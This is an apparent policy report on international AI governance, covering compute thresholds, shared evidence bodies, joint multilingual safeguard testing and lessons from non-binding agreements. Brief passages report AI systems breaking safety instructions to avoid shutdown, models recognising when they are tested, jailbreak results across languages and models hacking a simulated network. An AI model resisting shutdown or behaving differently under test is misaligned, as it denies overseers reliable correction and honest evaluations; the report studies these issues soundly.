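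Companies have an incentive to release first where the rules are lightest. A developer could launch in a lenient country, fix the problems that users find there, and enter the EU later with a better safety record. The lenient country's residents would in effect be testing the product. The incentive is weaker when the strict market is large. The EU's powers cover any company offering a general-purpose model there, wherever its headquarters are, and staying out means giving up many customers. A company would lose fewer by staying out of a small country with the same rules.

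### Gaps that spread with the model

If the developer published the example model's weights, anyone in the world could download them, so any gaps in the rules that governed its release would affect other countries too. South Korea's and California's frontier rules would not have required any safety testing.

The EU would have required testing if the developer offered the model there, since its exemptions for open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk. But its rules are looser once someone else modifies the weights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For this model, a third is 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the EU's threshold for a whole new model and far more than it takes to remove a model's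 safeguards.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, creates another gap. The Commission's guidelines do not count the compute that went into the large model, so someone could distil the example model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, keep some of its dangerous abilities, and stay below all three thresholds. The Commission can still designate such a model individually, but only if it knows about the model.

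Training compute is also becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting models use more computation while they answer. The three thresholds count computation used for fine-tuning but not for answering users. The Commission can adjust the EU threshold, and California's technology department must recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the state's definitions.

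Safety measures can also spread between countries. A developer that improves its safeguards to satisfy the Commission may find it simpler to sell the same version everywhere, which would benefit people in countries with no AI law. They could not rely on that benefit, however, because a company can usually change an online service's settings for each country.

### What governments could learn from having different rules

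Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench useless rules if they act too early and leave people unprotected if they wait. Trying several rules at once is one way to get evidence sooner. South Korea's duties for healthcare AI will have been in force for almost two years when the EU's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin. European officials could find out whether human overseers in Korean hospitals catch mistakes or approve whatever the software recommends.

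American states are also trying different rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with compulsory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Illinois will add independent audits in 2028. If the audits find serious problems that California's published frameworks had not revealed, that would be a good argument for requiring audits elsewhere.

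These experiments have no common measure of success, and South Korea's suspension of fines makes it harder to tell how companies would respond to a penalty. They are also better suited to failures that stay local, such as a bad triage tool that hospitals can withdraw and then share what they learned. Once a model's weights are published, no one can withdraw them to try a stricter rule.

### The thresholds planned at Seoul

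The ministers at Seoul had hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risk ready before the Paris summit. If they had succeeded, a model that passed an agreed threshold would have been a shared concern even among countries with different laws.

Some preparatory work followed, including an OECD public consultation on risk thresholds that summer. But neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration a year later contained thresholds or mentioned the plan. The governments never announced that they had dropped the idea. They had called the deadline an "ambition", so missing it did not break a promise.

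In February 2026, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues that global risk management was "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks". His government was about to host the New Delhi summit.

Companies wrote their own thresholds, the EU's code of practice called for risk tiers, and California defined catastrophic risk in law. None of these replaces what the ministers had planned, because California's definition sets how large a disaster must be to count, and the EU's code leaves each developer to write its own tiers. Governments still have not agreed how much a model can help with a biological weapon before it is too dangerous to release without safeguards.

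### Ways to reconcile the categories

The simplest remedy would be a common training-compute threshold. If South Korea and California adopted 10²⁵, the example model would exceed all three thresholds, and if the EU adopted 10²⁶, it would exceed none. Governments have moved towards the higher figure without negotiating it. Belfield traces 10²⁶ to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and South Korean officials considered American practice when they chose their threshold.

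Belfield defends compute thresholds by arguing that compute is known before training, whereas officials often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. This is a good reason to use thresholds to choose which models to examine, but they are a poor way to decide which models are dangerous. A shared threshold also would not make developers' duties the same in every country. South Korea, for example, would still apply its extra conditions.

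Belfield goes much further and proposes an international agency to harmonise national rules and check that countries enforce them. Countries without a certified system could not import the most advanced AI chips. This would give governments a strong reason to take part, which the summits don't provide. Belfield admits that the plan depends on frontier training continuing to need enormous amounts of compute. The plan also builds on compute-based rules in the main AI countries, and the United States lost its federal rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

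Technical standards would let countries keep their own categories but test models in the same way. In the EU, a company that follows a recognised standard is legally presumed to comply. Progress on these standards has been slow. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in its October 2026 update, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models.

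Mappings are faster. Officials compare two frameworks line by line and publish a table showing which requirements match. The US standards institute and Singapore did this for their voluntary frameworks in 2023. A company can use the table to avoid duplicating work, but the table has no legal force and cannot add a category that one framework lacks. A mapping between the EU and South Korea would only show that the example model has duties in one and no frontier duties in the other.

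Mutual recognition of tests would save more work. One government would accept another's evaluation as evidence but still make its own decision. California already has a limited form of recognition for incident reports. State officials may designate a federal rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and a developer can choose to meet the state requirement by following that rule. A developer that makes this choice and then breaks the federal rule also breaks California law. Countries could write similar clauses for each other's model tests.

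Countries could accept each other's test results only for tests they can inspect, which rules out the classified American benchmark for most of them. Accepting results would also spread mistakes, because a capability that one tester missed would go unnoticed in every country relying on that test. The countries with the most to gain are poorly equipped to spot such an error. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries in 2026 and found most of them weaker in technical evaluation than in setting up institutions. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for controlling how AI is deployed. A sensible agreement would therefore include the testers' methods as well as their results, and pay for some tests to be repeated independently.

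Red lines are agreed limits that no developer may cross, whatever category its model is in. Governments could agree, for example, that nobody may release a model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. The summit declarations contain no red lines, but in September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures urged governments to agree on some by the end of 2026.

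A red line needs an agreed test and an authority with the power to stop a release. The European Commission has had that power in the EU since August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that American senators were negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. If the bill passed, the EU and the US could each stop a release, but they would have no agreement on when they should.

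### National tailoring or a common floor?

The case for national tailoring is strongest for uses of AI. A triage tool trained on records from Seoul might rank patients badly in a rural Kenyan clinic, where different diseases are common and the nearest hospital is hours away. Kenyan health officials are better placed to judge that than delegates at a summit. Supporters of tailoring can also point to the uncertain science. Countries can learn from each other's bad rules, whereas a mistake in a global rule would be harder to notice and much harder to repeal.

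Advocates of a common floor (a minimum standard that every country applies) reply that a government can only tailor rules for the people it governs. If California sets its threshold too high and someone uses a published model to start an epidemic, most of the victims will be people who had no say in it. The World Internet Conference argued in 2025 that individual countries struggle to constrain AI effectively and that none can remain unaffected. It wants a system centred on the United Nations, but the argument for a common floor doesn't depend on which institution runs it.

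The strongest counterargument is that a minimum standard can become a maximum. Negotiators would probably have to set it low to win over the United States, China and the EU, and companies would then cite it against any country that wanted stricter rules. The Senate draft shows how this can happen within one country, since a single federal standard would replace stricter state laws. An international agreement could avoid the legal problem by expressly allowing stricter national rules, though political pressure against them would remain.

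The case for a floor is convincing for the few capabilities whose harm can cross borders, but weak for almost everything else. A narrow floor would require the developer of the example model to test it for biological and cyber dangers wherever the company was based, even though the model is below two of the three thresholds. Health authorities would still regulate the triage tool. Governments would still have to agree on how much help with a pathogen is too much, the question the Seoul ministers set out to answer before the Paris summit.

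## Who supplies the shared evidence on frontier risks?

Governments get their common evidence on frontier risks from three sources: the International AI Safety Report, which began at the Bletchley summit; a United Nations panel of 40 experts; and a network of ten government testing bodies. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel review published research, while the network's members test models themselves. None of the three has authority over governments, and China is not a member of the testing network.

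| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel | Network of institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Independent writers under a chair | 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly | Staff of the members' institutes |
| Who can object to the text | Government nominees, companies and others comment; the writers decide | The panel's own members | The member institutes |
| Policy recommendations | None | None, under its mandate | Advice on testing methods only |
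| United States | Not on the 2026 list of nominating countries | Two experts, in a personal capacity | Member |
| China | Nominated an adviser | Two experts, in a personal capacity | Not a member |

### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio has chaired both editions of the report, published in January 2025 and February 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

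Bengio and colleagues report that they wrote the 2026 edition as a team of more than 30 people, and that outside specialists commented on early drafts. A full draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The panel could give only technical feedback, which the writers took up "where appropriate". So neither governments nor company reviewers, which included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, could veto any of the text.

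The drawback is that governments can ignore the text. None of them approved it, and a disclaimer states that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. The nominating countries include China, India and Britain but not the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Its evidence was firmest on harms already happening, such as fraud and fake intimate images. Criminals and state-linked hackers were using AI in real attacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The report left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

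The International AI Safety Report found that AI models could give expert-level laboratory instructions relevant to biological weapons, but that it was hard to judge how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still hindered people trying to make them. It also concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities needed to cause a loss of control, but were improving in relevant ones, such as working without supervision.

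The writers also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be afterwards. Tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks, and new abilities sometimes appear unpredictably. Researchers still understand little of how models work inside, and developers have commercial reasons to withhold what they know. Models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested. A reassuring test result is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

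Annual reports also go out of date quickly. The writers used evidence published before December 2025. The UN panel later cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length grows three- to eightfold in a year, so a figure that was right in one edition could be badly wrong before the next.

### The UN Scientific Panel

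The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to the United Nations, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, no more than two from any country, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three-year terms.

In March the UN panel's members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. Bengio therefore chairs both main international assessments, and the UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report several times. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at a policy forum in July saw views on AI risk converging, partly because the two reports covered the same issues. This convergence is useful for diplomacy, but it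 supports those views less strongly than agreement between two unconnected groups would.

The panel had about three months to write its first report. It met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. It released the report on 1 July 2026, days before presenting it to the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

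The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers more topics than Bengio's other report, including children's rights, farming and the languages that AI serves badly. On frontier risks, the panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents would follow their instructions. In laboratory tests, systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel also found that AI was making it easier for people without expert training to develop dangerous biological agents, but considered the extent of this risk poorly understood.

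The panel also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from company policies to laws, and found little evidence of how well they work. Military AI was outside its mandate.

The panel made no policy recommendations. Its mandate calls for reports that are relevant to policy without prescribing it, and Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. The members did not keep strictly to this. They wrote that "more sustained processes are needed" for talks between governments, scientists and frontier developers, and called a UN platform "one promising option", which is close to a recommendation and favours the UN, which set up the panel.

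Governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line, but they do not approve the UN AI panel's text. A government that has approved a sentence about the climate cannot easily dismiss it later, an advantage that neither AI report has. However, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* puts the IPCC's assessment cycle at six to seven years, which would be too slow to be useful for frontier AI.

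### Is the UN panel independent?

A week after the panel's report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argued that the panel had not shown that it was independent of either industry or governments. The report named the donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much they gave or on what conditions, and it included no declarations of members' interests. The panel warned that developers often assess their own systems, yet relied heavily on developers' figures. It also gave catastrophic risk a prominent place without explaining how it ranked its topics.

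The critics said none of this was evidence that anyone had captured the panel. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed creating it. The critics asked the panel to publish its method for reaching conclusions, keep public records of its deliberations and show where members disagreed. They also wanted a standing committee on conflicts of interest, pooled funding, and a clear separation from the secretariat, which is part of a UN office with its own policy mandate.

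The UN had answered some of this criticism before it appeared. In its published FAQ, it states that members must disclose potential conflicts of interest and that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. The staff who help with drafting report to the panel on matters of substance. This largely answers the worry that governments might edit the text, but not the complaint about money and interests, because readers of the report cannot see what the members disclosed.

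The complaint that the report doesn't show how many members disagree is also convincing. The report reflects a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing engineered pandemics would want to know whether two members or fifteen dissented on biological risk.

### The network of government institutes

The third source began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It has published three joint tests.

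The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot exercise in November 2024. The second exercise, in early 2025, had a strand on cybersecurity and a larger one on languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language strand, in which institutes from the nine members other than the United States checked whether models' safeguards still worked in languages other than English.

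The institutes chose two models with published weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime, along with "jailbreaks", which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Singapore ran the prompts in every language. Another AI model graded the answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and staff at the institutes then graded them by hand.

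Human graders judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. The institutes did not reveal which model was which. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. Surprisingly, privacy safeguards did worse in English than in other languages.

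The AI grader was often wrong, disagreeing with the human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Its most common error was to accept an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. The human grades were imperfect too, since most languages had few graders. The results also came from a single run in each language.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. The United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan led it, and it covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that the institutes applied what they had learned from the language tests and used two AI graders instead of one. The United States did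 not take part.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who did what in all three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya designed new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but the researchers found no record that it ran a model in any of them. They found no record of Canada running one either, so national wealth does not explain the difference. The records do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

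Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise by the whole network, but smaller groups have continued to run them. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the Singaporean and South Korean institutes tested whether agents leak data when nobody is attacking them, using 12 routine tasks such as setting up a new employee.

### Why did the network drop "safety" from its name?

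In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) quotes the official explanation, a "re-focus" on long-term priorities that emphasizes developing testing methods.

The new name signalled a narrower ambition, which was to agree on how to measure what a model can do and leave each government to decide how much danger to accept. The change probably also suited the United States, whose own institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes American aims in the network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence".

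Because a member has stated that aim, China is unlikely to join soon. Its absence is the network's largest gap, since American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. India is not a member either, although it hosted the 2026 summit and has its own AI Safety Institute. The network has nevertheless tested models in Hindi and Telugu.

China is building its own channels for sharing evidence on frontier risks. Tanner and colleagues report that a Chinese government research academy launched an initiative in July 2026 inviting organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation tools. In November the World Internet Conference called for coordinated safety evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". The network's members want much the same kind of evidence, but they and China have no joint tests to produce it.

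### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the network published its points of consensus on automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points. Under these points, testers should decide in advance what a test is for, report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the test, check their results for faults, state how uncertain they are, and consider different languages and cultures.

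These are ordinary rules of good science. The members had not settled the harder questions of how much testers should reveal, how to test a complete product instead of the model inside it, and whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished a fuller guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July 2026. One of its rules is that testers comparing models should always score them in the same way, but may prompt them differently if the aim is to find out the most that each can do.

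The guide does not cover agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person with a task, or the interpretation of results. A government worried about biological weapons or loss of control would need most of these. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members will next pay particular attention to agents.

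### Can one government rely on another's test?

A government can rely on a foreign test that finds a dangerous ability much more than on one that finds none. If British testers show that a model can break into a well-protected network, the same model has that ability in Brazil. If they find no such ability, the model may still have it, because the testers may have used poor prompts, stopped too early or tested a model that recognised the test.

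*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026, reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. This is good evidence of a serious hacking ability, but other governments cannot infer from it how often an attack on their own power companies would succeed, because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

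Another government would need the same access to the model to check a result like this. The network's language tests avoided the problem by using models that anyone can download. Testing a closed model before release, or with its safeguards off, requires the developer's cooperation. The American institute has agreements with five leading companies for testing before release, but most governments have no similar agreements. They can test the public version once it is on sale, but by then it is too late to influence the release, and the tests may not reveal what the model can do without its safeguards.

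Secrecy makes the evidence harder to check. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends openness by default, with exceptions for successful jailbreaks and test questions about making weapons, which could help an attacker. It also advises keeping part of a test unpublished, because developers might otherwise train later models on the answers. Testers could share sensitive details with trusted governments, such as the network's members. A country outside the network might receive only a summary and would then have to trust the testers.

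Tests of safeguards are especially hard to transfer between countries, because the law can differ as well as the language. One prompt in the joint tests used T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* to check whether a model would help someone violate copyright. The Canadian testers pointed out that Eliot's work had been out of copyright in their country since 2016, so a response that failed the test elsewhere could be acceptable in Canada.

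The AI graders can also be least reliable for the countries that most need foreign help. In the third exercise, they did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A Kenyan ministry that accepted an automated score from abroad could be relying on a grader that misjudges answers in Kiswahili, so it would need its own Kiswahili speakers to check a sample.

Even when two institutes test the same ability in the same language, a difference in their scores may be due to chance. The Canadian institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On a new set of similar questions, its score could plausibly fall between 74% and 89%. Another model that scored 87% might be no better, yet a government with a risk threshold of 85% would treat the two differently.

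More joint testing would help, provided more countries do the testing. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. An institute that has run a test itself can repeat it on the next model and can more easily spot mistakes in other institutes' tests.

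## When have non-binding international agreements changed behaviour?

Some non-binding agreements have changed what governments do. At four nuclear security summits, countries promised to give up material that could be used in bombs, and many of them did. An international body with no power to make law has pushed governments around the world to rewrite their rules on money laundering. But governments keep many summit promises only because they had already planned to do what they promised.

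### Why governments choose soft law, and how it can work

Political scientists describe an international agreement by how strongly it obliges states, how precise it is, and how much authority it gives to a third party such as a court. Hard law is strong on all three. Soft law is weaker on at least one, so the term covers both vague treaties and precise but non-binding standards.

A government that signs a non-binding agreement gives up less control over its own affairs than it would under a treaty. It can also change course more easily if it has misjudged the problem, which is useful when the problem is new. However, Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, treat hard and soft law as possible complements but also as antagonists, since a government that dislikes a binding rule can promote a softer text to undercut it.

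Soft law can work by changing what officials expect of each other. Once most countries inspect their reactors in a certain way, a government that doesn't has to explain itself. Reputation matters too, because a leader who breaks a promise made in front of fifty others will find it harder to persuade them to accept the next one. In peer review, a government's record is examined by officials from other countries who know the usual excuses. A country can also turn the soft rule into domestic law.

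Nobody can observe what a government would have done without an agreement, so the best available evidence that an agreement changed behaviour is a government doing something it had long failed to do, or progress that stops when the pressure ends.

### The Nuclear Security Summits

President Obama started the Nuclear Security Summits in 2010 to keep highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, the materials for a nuclear bomb, away from terrorists. More than 50 leaders met every two years until 2016.

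Leaders attending the Nuclear Security Summits were each expected to bring a national pledge, or "house gift". *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2016) counts 60 of these at the first summit and reports that countries had fulfilled more than 90% of them by the second, in 2012. The 2012 summit introduced joint pledges, or "gift baskets", which any group of countries could offer without waiting for the rest to agree. These had between three and 35 signatories. *The Nuclear Security Summits* (White House, 2016) counts more than 260 national pledges over the first three summits and reports that countries carried out over three quarters of them.

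These rates make the summits look more effective than they were. The organisers had invited leaders to announce things they had recently done as well as things they planned to do, so a pledge could already be fulfilled when it was made. Some of the joint pledges were also undemanding. In 2016, 29 countries signed one on cybersecurity at nuclear facilities, in which they agreed to take part in two workshops, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from Obama's last Nuclear Security Summit*.

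The amount of material removed is better evidence. Cann and colleagues report that countries recovered or eliminated more than 1,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and that the number of countries holding such material fell from 32 in 2010 to 24 by the end of 2015. The weight removed is less than 0.1% of the roughly 2,000 tonnes that the White House estimated to exist in civilian and military programmes. But terrorists need only enough for one bomb, so the number of places they could steal it from matters more than the total weight. According to the White House, the material removed came from more than 50 facilities in 30 countries and was enough for over 150 weapons.

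Governments had long planned some of these removals, and the summits only sped them up. Ukraine is stronger evidence that the summits changed behaviour. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Materials*, efforts to remove highly enriched uranium from the country had failed for nearly two decades until the United States made Ukraine's place at the summits depend on its removal. The last of the uranium was gone by the time of the 2012 summit, two years before Russia seized Crimea.

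The nuclear security summits also got countries to accept more scrutiny and some new legal duties. Before the 2012 summit, governments rejected a common template for reporting on their promises, but more than 90% of participants still published voluntary progress reports at the 2012 and 2014 summits. Twenty-six participating countries acted on pledges to ratify an amendment to the main treaty on protecting nuclear material. The amendment entered into force in 2016 and remains the only binding international agreement that requires physical protection of nuclear materials and facilities.

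Progress slowed after the last Nuclear Security Summit in 2016. *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* (Neakrase, 2026) reports that only two more countries have eliminated their weapons-usable material since then. A group of senior officials, formed to continue the work, struggled to keep its members' attention and went dormant during the pandemic. In 2024, for the first time, ministers at the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear security conference failed to agree on a declaration.

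The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that scores countries' nuclear security, linked the slowdown to the end of the summits in its 2020 index (Neakrase, 2020). The end of the summits probably contributed, but it was not the only cause. *Global Nuclear Security Progress Stalled* (Tabirian, 2016) reported that NTI had found no improvement in security measures since 2014, when another summit was still to come. The countries most willing to give up their material had probably done so early, and the pandemic and the war in Ukraine later took up governments' attention.

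A few joint pledges lasted because their sponsors had moved them to the International Atomic Energy Agency, where any country could join them. Belgium and the United States still lead one on insider threats, and people from more than 50 countries attended its symposium in March 2024. Most of the other pledges moved there have stagnated. The agency's support kept them officially in existence, but they also needed a government willing to do the work.

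### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its 40 Recommendations are not legally binding, but the FATF can pressure governments much more effectively than the nuclear summits could.

Experts from other countries review each country in a process called mutual evaluation. According to *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a La Trobe University study, they rate its laws and institutions against each FATF Recommendation and, since 2013, have also judged how well the system works in practice. FATF monitors both members and non-members.

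A bad evaluation can put a country on a public list. One trigger is fifteen or more ratings of "non-compliant" or "partially compliant", according to the Basel Institute on Governance (2025), an anti-corruption organisation. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, says the country then has a year to fix the problems. If it doesn't, FATF names it publicly, usually on the "grey list" of countries that are under increased monitoring and working with FATF. For countries on the "black list", FATF calls on governments to make their banks carry out extra checks.

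White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing* describes restrictions on cross-border payments, difficulty getting credit and less foreign investment for listed countries. The law firm also found that 88% of the countries on FATF's lists were on the European Union's own list of high-risk countries, for which EU law requires extra checks. If a country ignores a non-binding Recommendation, its banks may therefore face binding rules abroad.

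The pressure has changed laws more than practice. FATF's review of its results in 120 countries found that they had passed better laws over about ten years but had largely treated the changes as a box-ticking exercise, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. FATF has since tightened the process. Slaughter and May's *Financial Crime* reports that FATF planned to evaluate countries every six years instead of ten, and to give them three years after an evaluation to fix their failings before "enhanced measures" applied automatically.

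There is less evidence that listing reduces the crimes themselves. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* found that terrorism was still increasing in countries three years after they were listed. FATF picks countries that already have serious problems, and terrorism might have risen faster without listing, so this doesn't show that listing failed. But better banking laws alone don't show that a country has become safer.

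### The Basel Committee

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets standards for banks, including how much capital they must hold to absorb losses. Its members are central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions with 90% of the world's banking assets, according to the committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* (2025). The committee cannot make law, so each member writes the standards into its own rules, and the committee publishes a review of how closely those rules match the standards.

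The committee finished the latest part of Basel III, its current standards, between 2017 and 2019. Members were supposed to apply it from 1 January 2023, with five years to phase in some elements. By 30 September 2026, three quarters of members had published rules adopting all the final standards, but only 47% had put them fully into effect, according to the Basel Committee (2026). The revised rules on credit risk (the risk that borrowers won't repay) were in force in about 85% of jurisdictions, but those on market risk (the risk of losses from trading) in just over 40%.

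This is slow, but still impressive for standards that no country is legally required to adopt. Supervisors follow them partly because a bank that meets them is easier to trust abroad. Shared standards also reassure each country that its banks don't bear the expense of holding more capital than their foreign rivals.

That second motive can also delay the standards, because a delay in one large financial centre gives the others a reason to wait. The UK postponed its rules by another year, to January 2027, to allow more time for American plans to become clear, according to JD Supra's *Prudential regulation in 2026*. American regulators published proposals in March 2026 that included adjustments specific to the United States (Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* (2026) compares them with the European and British versions).

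Members can also depart from the standards without a formal penalty. The committee once judged the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", as GlobalCapital's *Regulator Says EU Messed Up Capital Rules* reported. The judgement was embarrassing, but the committee could not order the EU to change them.

### Do governments keep their summit promises?

Volunteers at the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group have tracked summit promises since 1996. They choose a set of priority promises from each G7 summit and use public information to score what each member has done about them. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the promise. The group averages these scores and converts them to a percentage:

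compliance (%) = 50 × (average score + 1)

A promise that every member only partly kept would therefore score 50%.

*2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) scored 20 of the 148 promises from the 2025 summit in Canada. The average compliance score was 80%, compared with 92% for the 2024 summit and 96% for the 2023 summit. Two of the 20 promises were mainly about AI, but neither concerned the risks of frontier models. One was to "sustain investments" in programmes that help small businesses adopt AI, and the other was to use AI in energy systems. Both scored 88%.

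In *G7 AI Governance*, Kirton (2025) reports average compliance of 92% with AI promises made since 2018, and takes this as evidence that governments do at home what their leaders promise at summits. But the average covers only four of the 57 AI promises made from 2018 to 2024. One of the four, from 2019, was to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", and it scored 100%. In *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, Kirton (2026) gives a much lower average of 74%, which appears to cover a broader group of promises. *G7 France* reports the same average for 22 promises on digital technology, AI and quantum computing together.

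The main weakness of all these scores is that governments tend to promise what they already intend to do. A government that has already budgeted for an AI programme can promise to "sustain" it, spend the money and receive full marks, even though the summit changed nothing. The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) contains an even clearer example. Leaders had promised to "work together to promote international cooperation" on AI and to hold further discussions about governing it, a commitment that seems hard to break. All 20 members, including the United States, China and Russia, scored 100%.

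Compliance is not always so high when a promise requires something new. The lowest score from the 2025 summit, 31%, was for a promise to develop a roadmap for critical minerals markets, with minimum criteria and better tracing of supplies. No member fully complied, and France, Germany and Japan each scored −1. One promise can't establish a pattern, but this one suggests that a high average partly reflects how easy the promises are to keep.

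A fairer test would concentrate on promises that governments seemed likely to break. Rapson and Kirton (2024) describe online simulators designed to help leaders focus on important promises at risk of being broken. Researchers could compare the simulators' predictions with what governments later did, and see whether extra attention from a summit made governments more likely to keep their promises.

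### What separates the successes from the failures?

Five conditions help to explain why some of these agreements changed more than others.

| Condition | Nuclear Security Summits | FATF | Basel Committee | G7 promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises that others can check | Often, especially removals of material | Yes, against 40 Recommendations | Yes, against detailed standards | Sometimes |
| Regular review | Voluntary reports every two years, until 2016 | Mutual evaluations | Published reviews of each member | Annual scores from outside volunteers |
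| Standing staff | None of their own | Yes | Yes | None |
| Cost for falling short | Embarrassment, or in Ukraine's case exclusion | Public listing and costlier access to finance | Criticism and some loss of trust | Embarrassment |
| Agreement among the states that matter most | Broad at first; Russia declined the 2016 summit | Broad on the standards | Broad, but with delays and local exceptions | Among members only; China is outside |

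The first requirement is a promise that others can check, because otherwise nobody can show that it was broken. Outsiders could confirm that Ukraine's uranium had left the country, but they had no way to show that the G20 had failed to promote cooperation.

Monitoring alone does not ensure that countries comply. The G7's minerals roadmap was specific and researchers reviewed it, yet it had the lowest compliance score of its year. FATF changed laws more reliably because a country that ignored a bad evaluation could lose money. Diplomatic consequences may also work, since the prospect of missing a summit with the American president seems to have been enough to change Ukraine's behaviour.

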